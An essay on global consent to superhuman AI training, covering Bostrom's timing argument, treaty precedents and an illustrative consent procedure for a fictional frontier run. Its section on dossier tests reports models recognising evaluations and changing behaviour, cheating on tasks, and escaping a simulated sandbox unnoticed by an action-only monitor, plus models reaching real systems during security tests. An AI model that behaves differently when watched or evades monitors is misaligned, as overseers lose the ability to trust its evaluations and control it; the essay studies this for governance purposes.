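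Bostrom's 2026 paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out future generations. In the comments on the LessWrong version, he writes that he wouldn't defend this as the correct approach all things considered. In another reply, he points out that voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live in the distant future. He is probably right, but this suggests that a vote would protect those people badly, not that they don't matter.

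### What refusal costs

People who refuse superhuman AI also decide for others. Bostrom compares humanity to a heart patient considering dangerous surgery. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a well-controlled superhuman AI could find cures for all diseases and reverse ageing. A woman with terminal cancer might want to take the risk, but she could die because other people voted to wait.

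Bostrom also calculates how long it is worth waiting for safety research. If this research reduced the risk of extinction by a tenth each year, then under his basic model the best time to launch would be when the risk had fallen to about 19%. Another year of research would then lower the risk by about two percentage points, but during that year about 2% of the population would die who would have survived a launch. The wait would be about eight months if the initial risk was 20%, and about nine years if it was 50%.

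Häggström complains that Bostrom "says not a word about consent". This is a serious gap in the comparison with surgery, because a heart patient chooses the operation for herself. A surgeon may not operate on a hundred unwilling patients even if this would increase their average life expectancy. The formula calculates what people could gain on certain assumptions, and Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself.

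Bostrom's point about delay is still a good one. Leaving someone ill may be less bad than exposing them to a new danger, but a government that bans superhuman AI also stops other people from developing a possible cure, so it owes the patients a justification. Enforcing the ban could harm other people too. Bostrom warns that it might require a powerful system of control or push the work into secret military projects.

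Nozick discusses who should pay when safety rules restrict people. He says neighbours who stop a factory from using a dangerous process don't have to compensate its owner. He is more sympathetic to a person with epilepsy who is banned from driving, since they lose a great deal for the safety of others and might never have hurt anyone. The cancer patient has an even better claim to compensation because she wasn't endangering anybody. If the world refused superhuman AI, it would be fair to spend more on medical research, including narrower AI systems that look for treatments.

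Voters might also neglect the people who lose most from waiting. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch. If the healthy and comfortable always decide, they could keep postponing the launch while others die. Some old people would vote to wait for their grandchildren's sake, though many grandchildren would want an early launch so that their grandparents could be cured.

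The harm from refusing is therefore another argument against giving one person a veto and against making any refusal permanent. Permission is still needed, because the patients who would take the risk can't agree to it for everyone else. The people deciding should hear from those patients and set a date to reconsider any refusal in light of new evidence about safety.

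## A consent procedure for a frontier training run, worked through

The regimes covered so far give different answers to the same few questions:

| Regime | Who consents | Trigger | Information | If there is no reply | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 articles on transboundary harm | Nobody outside the state of origin | A risk of significant harm abroad | Risk assessment and technical data | The state of origin may decide after six months | Talks and delay, then the work may go ahead |
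| Indigenous peoples' right to consent | The people, through its own institutions | Relocation, hazardous materials or a large project on its land | Scale, reversibility, harms and payments, in its own language | Not consent | Bars relocation and dumping; a state may override for a large project in exceptional cases |
| Canada's search for a used-fuel site | The host town and First Nation | A proposal to build there | Briefings and paid independent advice | Not consent | The developer looks elsewhere |
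| Basel Convention | The importing state and usually transit states | Each shipment of waste | Contents, disposal plant and health effects | The waste waits, except for some transit states | The waste stays where it is |
| Rotterdam Convention | The importing state | A listing that every party accepts | A guidance document on the chemical | Exports mostly stop for a year, then may resume | Exports stop, and the refuser gives up the chemical too |
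| Cartagena Protocol | The importing state | First import of an organism for release | Notification and risk assessment | Not consent, unless the importer chose otherwise | The organism stays out |
| 2018 decision on gene drives | Potentially affected communities, "where appropriate" | A release, even for an experiment | A case-by-case risk assessment | Not specified | Not specified |

Negotiators could combine the most protective of these parts into a consent rule for training a frontier model, meaning one at or near the highest capability reached so far. The procedure below illustrates what they might write. No government or organisation has proposed it.

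### The parts of the procedure

| Part | Rule | Model for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A planned training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, or further training of any model that already matches expert AI researchers on agreed tests | Written into the treaty, to avoid the Rotterdam veto over listings |
| Notice | The host government notifies every other party before the run | Cartagena, Article 8 |
| Risk dossier | The developer describes the run, and outside assessors whom it pays but does not choose estimate the danger | Cartagena, Article 15 and Annexes I and III |
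| Clock | 90 days to ask for missing information and 270 to decide, with a pause while the developer answers | Cartagena, Articles 9 and 10 |
| Silence | Never counts as consent | Cartagena, Article 10(5) |
| Refusal | Stops the run, even if the danger is uncertain | Cartagena, Article 10(6) |
| Same rule at home | A government that refuses must also stop comparable runs in its own territory, with no exemption for exports | Rotterdam, Article 10(9), made stricter |
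| False information | Consent obtained by misrepresentation is void | Basel, Article 9 |
| Release | Needs a separate consent after outsiders have tested the model | The phase-by-phase consent of Indigenous rights law |

The 10²⁶ figure is arbitrary. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes banning systems above 10²⁴ FLOP and regulating those from 10²¹ upwards, and Scher and colleagues also set their ban at 10²⁴. Those limits suit a treaty meant to halt AI development, but a consent rule set at 10²⁴ would require sending every government a dossier on models like gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train and which anyone can already download.

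Any fixed limit goes out of date as training methods improve. Miotti's draft would have the parties review the limit every year, but if they had to agree unanimously, a single AI power could block any change, much as Russia has kept chrysotile off the Rotterdam list. In the illustrative treaty, the limit therefore falls by two-thirds each year unless three-quarters of the parties vote to stop it. That rate roughly matches the estimated fall in the computing power needed for a given ability. The drawback is that after four years the limit would be close to 10²⁴, and the rule would cover many more developers.

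The capability trigger covers developers who improve an already strong model with little extra computing power. But it depends on tests, so it works less well in practice than in theory.

### One training run, from notice to decision

Suppose an invented American company, Northlake, wants to train a model called Osprey with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and all 193 members of the United Nations have joined the treaty. The United States sends the notice on 1 April 2027.

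The dossier gives the location of the data centre, the length of the run, the test results of Northlake's previous model, the measures for isolating Osprey, and the way to shut it down. It also covers the total risk of Northlake's two planned successors. The outside assessors put the chance of losing control during training between 0.1% and 3%, and explain why they can't narrow the range.

In June, India points out that the dossier contains no tests of whether the previous model could copy itself to other computers. Northlake takes 45 days to supply them, which moves the deadline from 27 December 2027 to 10 February 2028. Brazil then consents on condition that foreign inspectors can halt the run. Kenya refuses because it considers 3% far too high. Japan also refuses, so it must stop a Japanese company that was planning a run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

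By the deadline, 150 governments have consented, eight have refused and 35 haven't replied. The treaties in the table mostly let each importing state decide for itself, so the closest equivalent is to require every government's consent. Under that rule, Northlake can't start the run. Even if it persuaded the eight governments that refused, the 35 that haven't replied would still block it, perhaps without anyone there having opened the dossier.

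Silence on this scale is quite likely, since most parties to the Rotterdam Convention have failed to reply at least once. The best remedy is probably regional offices that assess dossiers for governments without enough staff and remind them to vote. The offices would need funding, and a government that relied on one would in effect be adopting its neighbours' judgment.

### Refusing the run, not only the product

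Kenya could ban Osprey at home without a treaty, but Kenyans would still be exposed if the model escaped from a data centre in Texas. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) likewise warns that national regulation may fail to protect even the country that adopts it.

Consent therefore has to cover the training itself, wherever it happens. Otherwise, Kenya's refusal would have no effect. This would place a heavy burden on the host, because the United States would have to give foreign governments a say over lawful work on its own territory. The Lake Lanoux arbitrators declined to presume such an obligation in a case about a dam.

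A government could also use its right to stop foreign training as leverage in unrelated negotiations. It might refuse Osprey because it wants lower tariffs, then call the risk acceptable once it gets them. The treaty could make such deals more embarrassing by requiring governments to publish reasons related to the system's dangers, but a capable foreign ministry could still find a safety reason for almost any refusal.

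The duty to follow the same rule at home would restrain Japan, which has companies that might train large models. It would do little to restrain a country with no such companies, which could refuse without giving up anything at home. That country's refusal should still count, because its people would face the same danger. But the duty is designed to expose protectionism, and it can't expose every other bad motive for refusing.

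### How many governments must agree

If each of the 193 governments independently agrees to a run with probability *p*, the chance that they all agree is *p*¹⁹³. When *p* is 0.99, the chance of unanimity is about 14%. When *p* is 0.95, it is about one in 20,000. For unanimity to have a 50% chance, each government would have to agree with probability 0.996.

Governments don't decide independently. They read the same scientific reports, follow their allies and vote in regional groups. If the 193 states acted as 20 blocs, each agreeing with probability 0.95, the chance of unanimity would rise to about 36%. Bargaining lowers the chance, since a government that knows it is the last obstacle can ask for a great deal. The calculation is therefore not a forecast, but it shows that a unanimity rule could stop most runs even if nearly all governments approved of nearly all of them.

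Some people would welcome that result, and a treaty could ban training openly if that were the aim. Unanimity is a poor way to find out what the world's governments want, because the outcome is the same whether one government objects or all do.

The main alternatives move the power to block from one group to another:

| Rule | Who can stop a run | Who can lose |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | Any state, including Tuvalu with its roughly 10,000 people | Everyone who wants the run |
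| Two-thirds of states | Any 65 states; the smallest 65 have about 1% of the world's people | Up to 64 states that refused |
| States with two-thirds of the world's people | India and China together, with about 35% | Up to a third of humanity, and most small states |
| The leading AI powers only | The United States or China | The four-fifths of humanity who live elsewhere |

Under the two-thirds rule, 129 governments must agree. If each government agreed independently with probability 0.6, a run would pass about 3% of the time; at 0.7, it would pass about 85% of the time. The result therefore reflects governments' general willingness to agree much more closely than under unanimity. But the 129 least populous states have only about 8% of the world's people, so in principle a small minority of humanity could accept the risk for the rest.

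Weighting votes by population prevents this, but small countries such as the Maldives would have almost no influence over a danger that could kill everyone in them. The choice of rule can also reverse the outcome. In the 2023 Rotterdam vote, most states supported the second list, but by India's count most of the world's people lived in the states that blocked it.

A vote limited to the leading powers, like the council in MIRI's draft agreement, would be quick, and those powers could enforce the result. But it would leave the decision to the two governments with the most to gain from approving the run.

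The fairest workable rule is probably a double majority, which requires consent from two-thirds of states that together contain two-thirds of the world's people. This would give both small states and large populations some protection, and no single government could block a run. But a run could be imposed on as many as 64 governments that had refused it. In Osprey's case, the 150 governments that consented would meet the requirement for states. Meeting the population requirement would depend on whether India and China were both among those that had not consented.

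Under a majority rule, the duty on refusers should also change. If Japan lost the vote, it would be exposed to Osprey's dangers, and it would be harsh to also forbid Japanese hospitals to use the model. The duty should therefore bar refusers from building such systems, but not from using one that others have approved. It should also end when a refuser is outvoted, or Japan would be the only country barred from a kind of training that everyone else had accepted.

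### Whether the tests in the dossier mean anything

Osprey doesn't exist yet when governments decide whether to allow its training, so the dossier has to rely heavily on tests of the previous model. Osprey's own tests come later, when Northlake asks for permission to release it. Both sets of results are hard to interpret if a model can detect that it's being tested.

Current models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI systems at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. The models rated a random test record as more test-like than a random real one between 76% and 89% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For each of the three companies they compared over time, the newest model did best. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety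 tests* that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to near American levels within a few months.

Li and colleagues asked the models directly, so their results don't show how often a model thinks about being tested without being asked. The UK AI Security Institute has more worrying evidence on this from its work on *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in 96% of cases in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation.

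A model that considers the possibility may not act on it, and the evidence about behaviour is mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2, then cheated in 7% of attempts instead of 34%. The same line only reduced the previous version's rate from 57% to 53%. This was a quick experiment on one task, and its author calls the findings very tentative.

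*SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash behaved unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its reasoning showed that it suspected a test, and in 39% of the other hazardous tasks. This comparison doesn't show that the suspicion caused the better behaviour. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the "correct" response in a simulated test, but decided that the testers probably wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it.

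Hsu and Arnesen (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* compared six models in safety tests and in similar decisions during real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but explaining the test's purpose shifted its success rate substantially, with correct and incorrect explanations having opposite effects.

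Governments can't simply assume that a model behaves somewhat worse than its dossier suggests, because tests might make its behaviour look better or worse than it is, and the size of the error depends on what the model thinks the testers want. Developers don't always supply the information needed to correct for this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's own tools linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made, up from between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

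Monitoring is also getting harder, which matters if Northlake replies that it will watch Osprey closely during training whatever the earlier tests show. In one of the AI Security Institute's experiments, models tried to break out of a simulated isolated environment while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of the runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The institute tested a version without its normal safeguards, but a model in training may not have them either.

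The best fix is to ask for consent repeatedly. The Institute for Security and Technology, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argues that tests before release are still necessary but that control should depend more on staged deployment, live monitoring and repeated authorisation. Governments could approve the first tenth of Osprey's training, have inspectors examine the result, and then decide whether training may continue. They could also require records of how the previous model behaved in real use, along with its test scores.

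Repeated consent would slow the developer down and give inspectors access to its systems for months, and the records could expose users' private conversations. It would also work only if the model's abilities grew gradually enough, because the next vote would come too late if Osprey became dangerous halfway through a stage.

### Trade secrets and dangerous details

A complete dossier would explain how Northlake trains its models, where its security is weakest, and perhaps how the previous model could help someone make a pathogen. If 193 governments received it, at least one would probably leak it or pass it to a domestic company.

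Developers already write something similar for themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers misaligned behaviour, internal monitoring and the limits of its evidence, and has a section on what the company redacts. One limitation it lists is that models' awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

Outside experts have reviewed part of Anthropic's Risk Report, but Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). It did neither, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. However, they worked only from the company's internal report, and they expected better terms next time. A foreign government could not reasonably consent on the basis of a review that the developer could have suppressed.

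The treaty could use two versions of the dossier. A small team of inspectors would see everything, including the model, and would publish a summary without needing the company's permission. For a biological danger, the summary would give the level of expertise at which the model could help, but not the steps. The Cartagena Protocol's rule against confidential summaries is a useful precedent.

Most governments would then be consenting on the basis of a summary. This would work only if they trusted the inspectors, so the team would have to include people from countries that don't build such systems. The United States and China might object to this more than to the rest of the procedure, because each would be letting foreigners study its most advanced technology.

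Many governments also lack staff who could critically assess even the summary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a review co-led by Chinese and British researchers, examined 24 countries using public information. Most had set up suitable institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. A shared team of inspectors would help such governments more than a longer dossier would.

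### The 270-day clock

The Cartagena Protocol's 270-day deadline suits seeds, which change slowly, but AI companies have been working much faster. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview is dated 7 April 2026. Mythos 5 followed on 9 June, as Schenck (2026) reports in *Anthropic's too-scary-to-release AI hacking tool is actually coming out*. After a version 5.1, Mythos 5.2 came out on 9 November, 216 days after the risk update, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If Anthropic had given notice of a new run on 7 April, governments would still have had 54 days to decide on it when Mythos 5.2 came out.

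These are publication and release dates, and developers often improve an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. The clock would therefore apply to every release only if the capability trigger also covered further training. Even so, tests of the previous model could be two versions out of date by the time anyone voted on the next one.

Better training methods could also let a company avoid the procedure by waiting. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, it falls by about 56% in 270 days. The older estimate that Ho and colleagues cite, a tenfold fall in cost every two years, gives almost the same figure. The Japanese company with a planned run of 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could wait nine months and get the same ability with about 9 × 10²⁵, without asking anyone. This is another reason for the limit to fall automatically. It should fall a little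 every month, because a yearly step would leave a gap just before each reduction.

The governments could shorten the deadline to 90 days, but more of them would then miss it. Starting the countdown earlier would be better. Northlake could give notice when it orders the chips for its data centre, long before it can train anything on them. Governments could also approve a series of similar runs for up to a year, as importing countries can for regular waste shipments under the Basel Convention.

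Earlier notice would make the wait much less expensive for the developer, but the dossier would be vaguer, because Northlake may not know in April which methods it will use the following January. The treaty would have to specify which changes reopen the decision, and a company that wanted to avoid a second vote would describe every change as minor.

### Countries outside the treaty and hidden runs

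Assuming that every country would join is optimistic. The United States is not a party to the Basel Convention or the Cartagena Protocol, and a non-party would not have to notify anyone. If Northlake moved its project to such a country, the vote on Osprey would affect where the danger came from but would not prevent it.

The parties could respond by refusing to sell chips, rent out computing power or buy AI services there, much as the Basel Convention bars most waste trade with non-parties. That might persuade a middle-sized country that depends on imported chips to join, but it would not persuade the United States, and the parties would lose access to many of the best AI systems. The main difference between this failure and the others is that no remedy with acceptable drawbacks works against a leading AI state that stays out.

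A government inside the treaty might also allow a secret run. Miotti's draft would require each state to report how much advanced hardware it has and where, and to let outsiders check. Scher and colleagues would add information from the chip supply chain, electricity use, intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. A run the size of Osprey would be hard to hide from all of these.

It would be easier to hide a training run inside a data centre that everyone knew about. A company might claim that its chips were answering customers' questions while some of them were training a new model. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices on the chips to distinguish the two, but the devices aren't ready yet. Until they are, inspectors would need continuing physical access to the chips, which is expensive and gives them an opportunity to spy.

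Even an honest developer may not know what its own systems have done. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. One incident, involving an early version of a model, took place in January 2026. A first search of roughly 141,000 records missed it, and Anthropic found it only in August. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other cases as serious.

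The incidents were not secret training runs, and the models had not escaped on purpose. But Northlake's dossier would also promise that its computers were isolated, and Northlake might believe this and be mistaken. Inspectors should therefore test the isolation themselves before the run starts, and the developer should have to report any breach to every party immediately. This could delay and embarrass Northlake, but the other repairs would be much more burdensome.

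### After the weights have spread

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights file and suitable computers can run the model. Once thousands of people have copied the file, nobody can take it back the way an exporter can take back waste. If Brazil withdrew its consent to Osprey after Northlake had published the weights, Northlake could delete its own copy, but other people could still run the model from theirs.

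This affects the whole procedure because many of its safeguards assume that mistakes can be corrected. After the weights had spread, governments could still withdraw their consent or declare it void for fraud, but this would only establish who was to blame.

The treaty could forbid developers from publishing the weights of any covered model and require them to keep every copy on monitored computers. Before training, Northlake would also have to demonstrate that inspectors could shut the system down. Northlake could still offer Osprey over the internet and withdraw the service if the parties changed their minds.

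A ban on publishing weights would most disadvantage people outside the leading companies. A university in Nairobi can study a downloaded model in detail, adapt it to Swahili and keep using it if the developer raises its prices. Under the ban, it would depend on an American or Chinese company for the strongest systems. Countries that want their own AI might reasonably oppose this, and the treaty could offer them guaranteed access in return. Even with a ban, someone could steal the weights, or a system could copy itself without permission.

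### What governments could adopt now

Giving notice doesn't require anyone to give up a veto. A government could require its own developers to announce any run above a certain size, then pass the announcement on to other governments with a summary of the risks. If Druzin and colleagues are right that international law already obliges states to protect people from this danger, sending a notice would be a modest first step towards fulfilling that duty.

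Shared dossiers could begin with existing institutions. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) agreed in May 2026 to work with its Australian counterpart on testing methods and share research findings, and the UK and Germany announced a collaboration a month later. An international network for AI measurement and evaluation also brings such institutes together. The World Internet Conference wants countries to coordinate their safety evaluations, verification and incident reports, and its contributors include large Chinese technology companies and state-linked research bodies. This is some evidence that sharing information need not be a Western project, although a company that contributes to a report hasn't agreed to share its files.

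Governments could also name an office to receive notices, train people to read them, and agree to warn each other when a system escapes. These measures would give Kenya the dossier nine months before the run instead of a press release afterwards, leaving time for public objections and customer pressure, though they would not stop Osprey.

A group of countries without leading AI companies could go further and adopt the rule on refusers among themselves, promising not to build superhuman AI while they object to others building it. Most would give up little, and their objections would be harder to dismiss as envy. Britain, France and Japan would give up more, so their promises would count for more.

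The remaining parts require the United States and China to accept that others can refuse consent to a training run. Without their agreement, the 270 days are only a waiting period, a missing reply has no legal effect, and a vote only records governments' opinions. The host government must also agree to give inspectors real access and to let a run be halted partway through. Neither government has shown any sign of accepting this, and the companies have so far agreed only to outside audits and short delays that they control.

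If the procedure starts with notice alone, a developer could tell the public that it had informed 193 governments and received few objections, and many people would mistake this for permission. Every notice should therefore state that neither receiving it nor failing to answer it amounts to consent.
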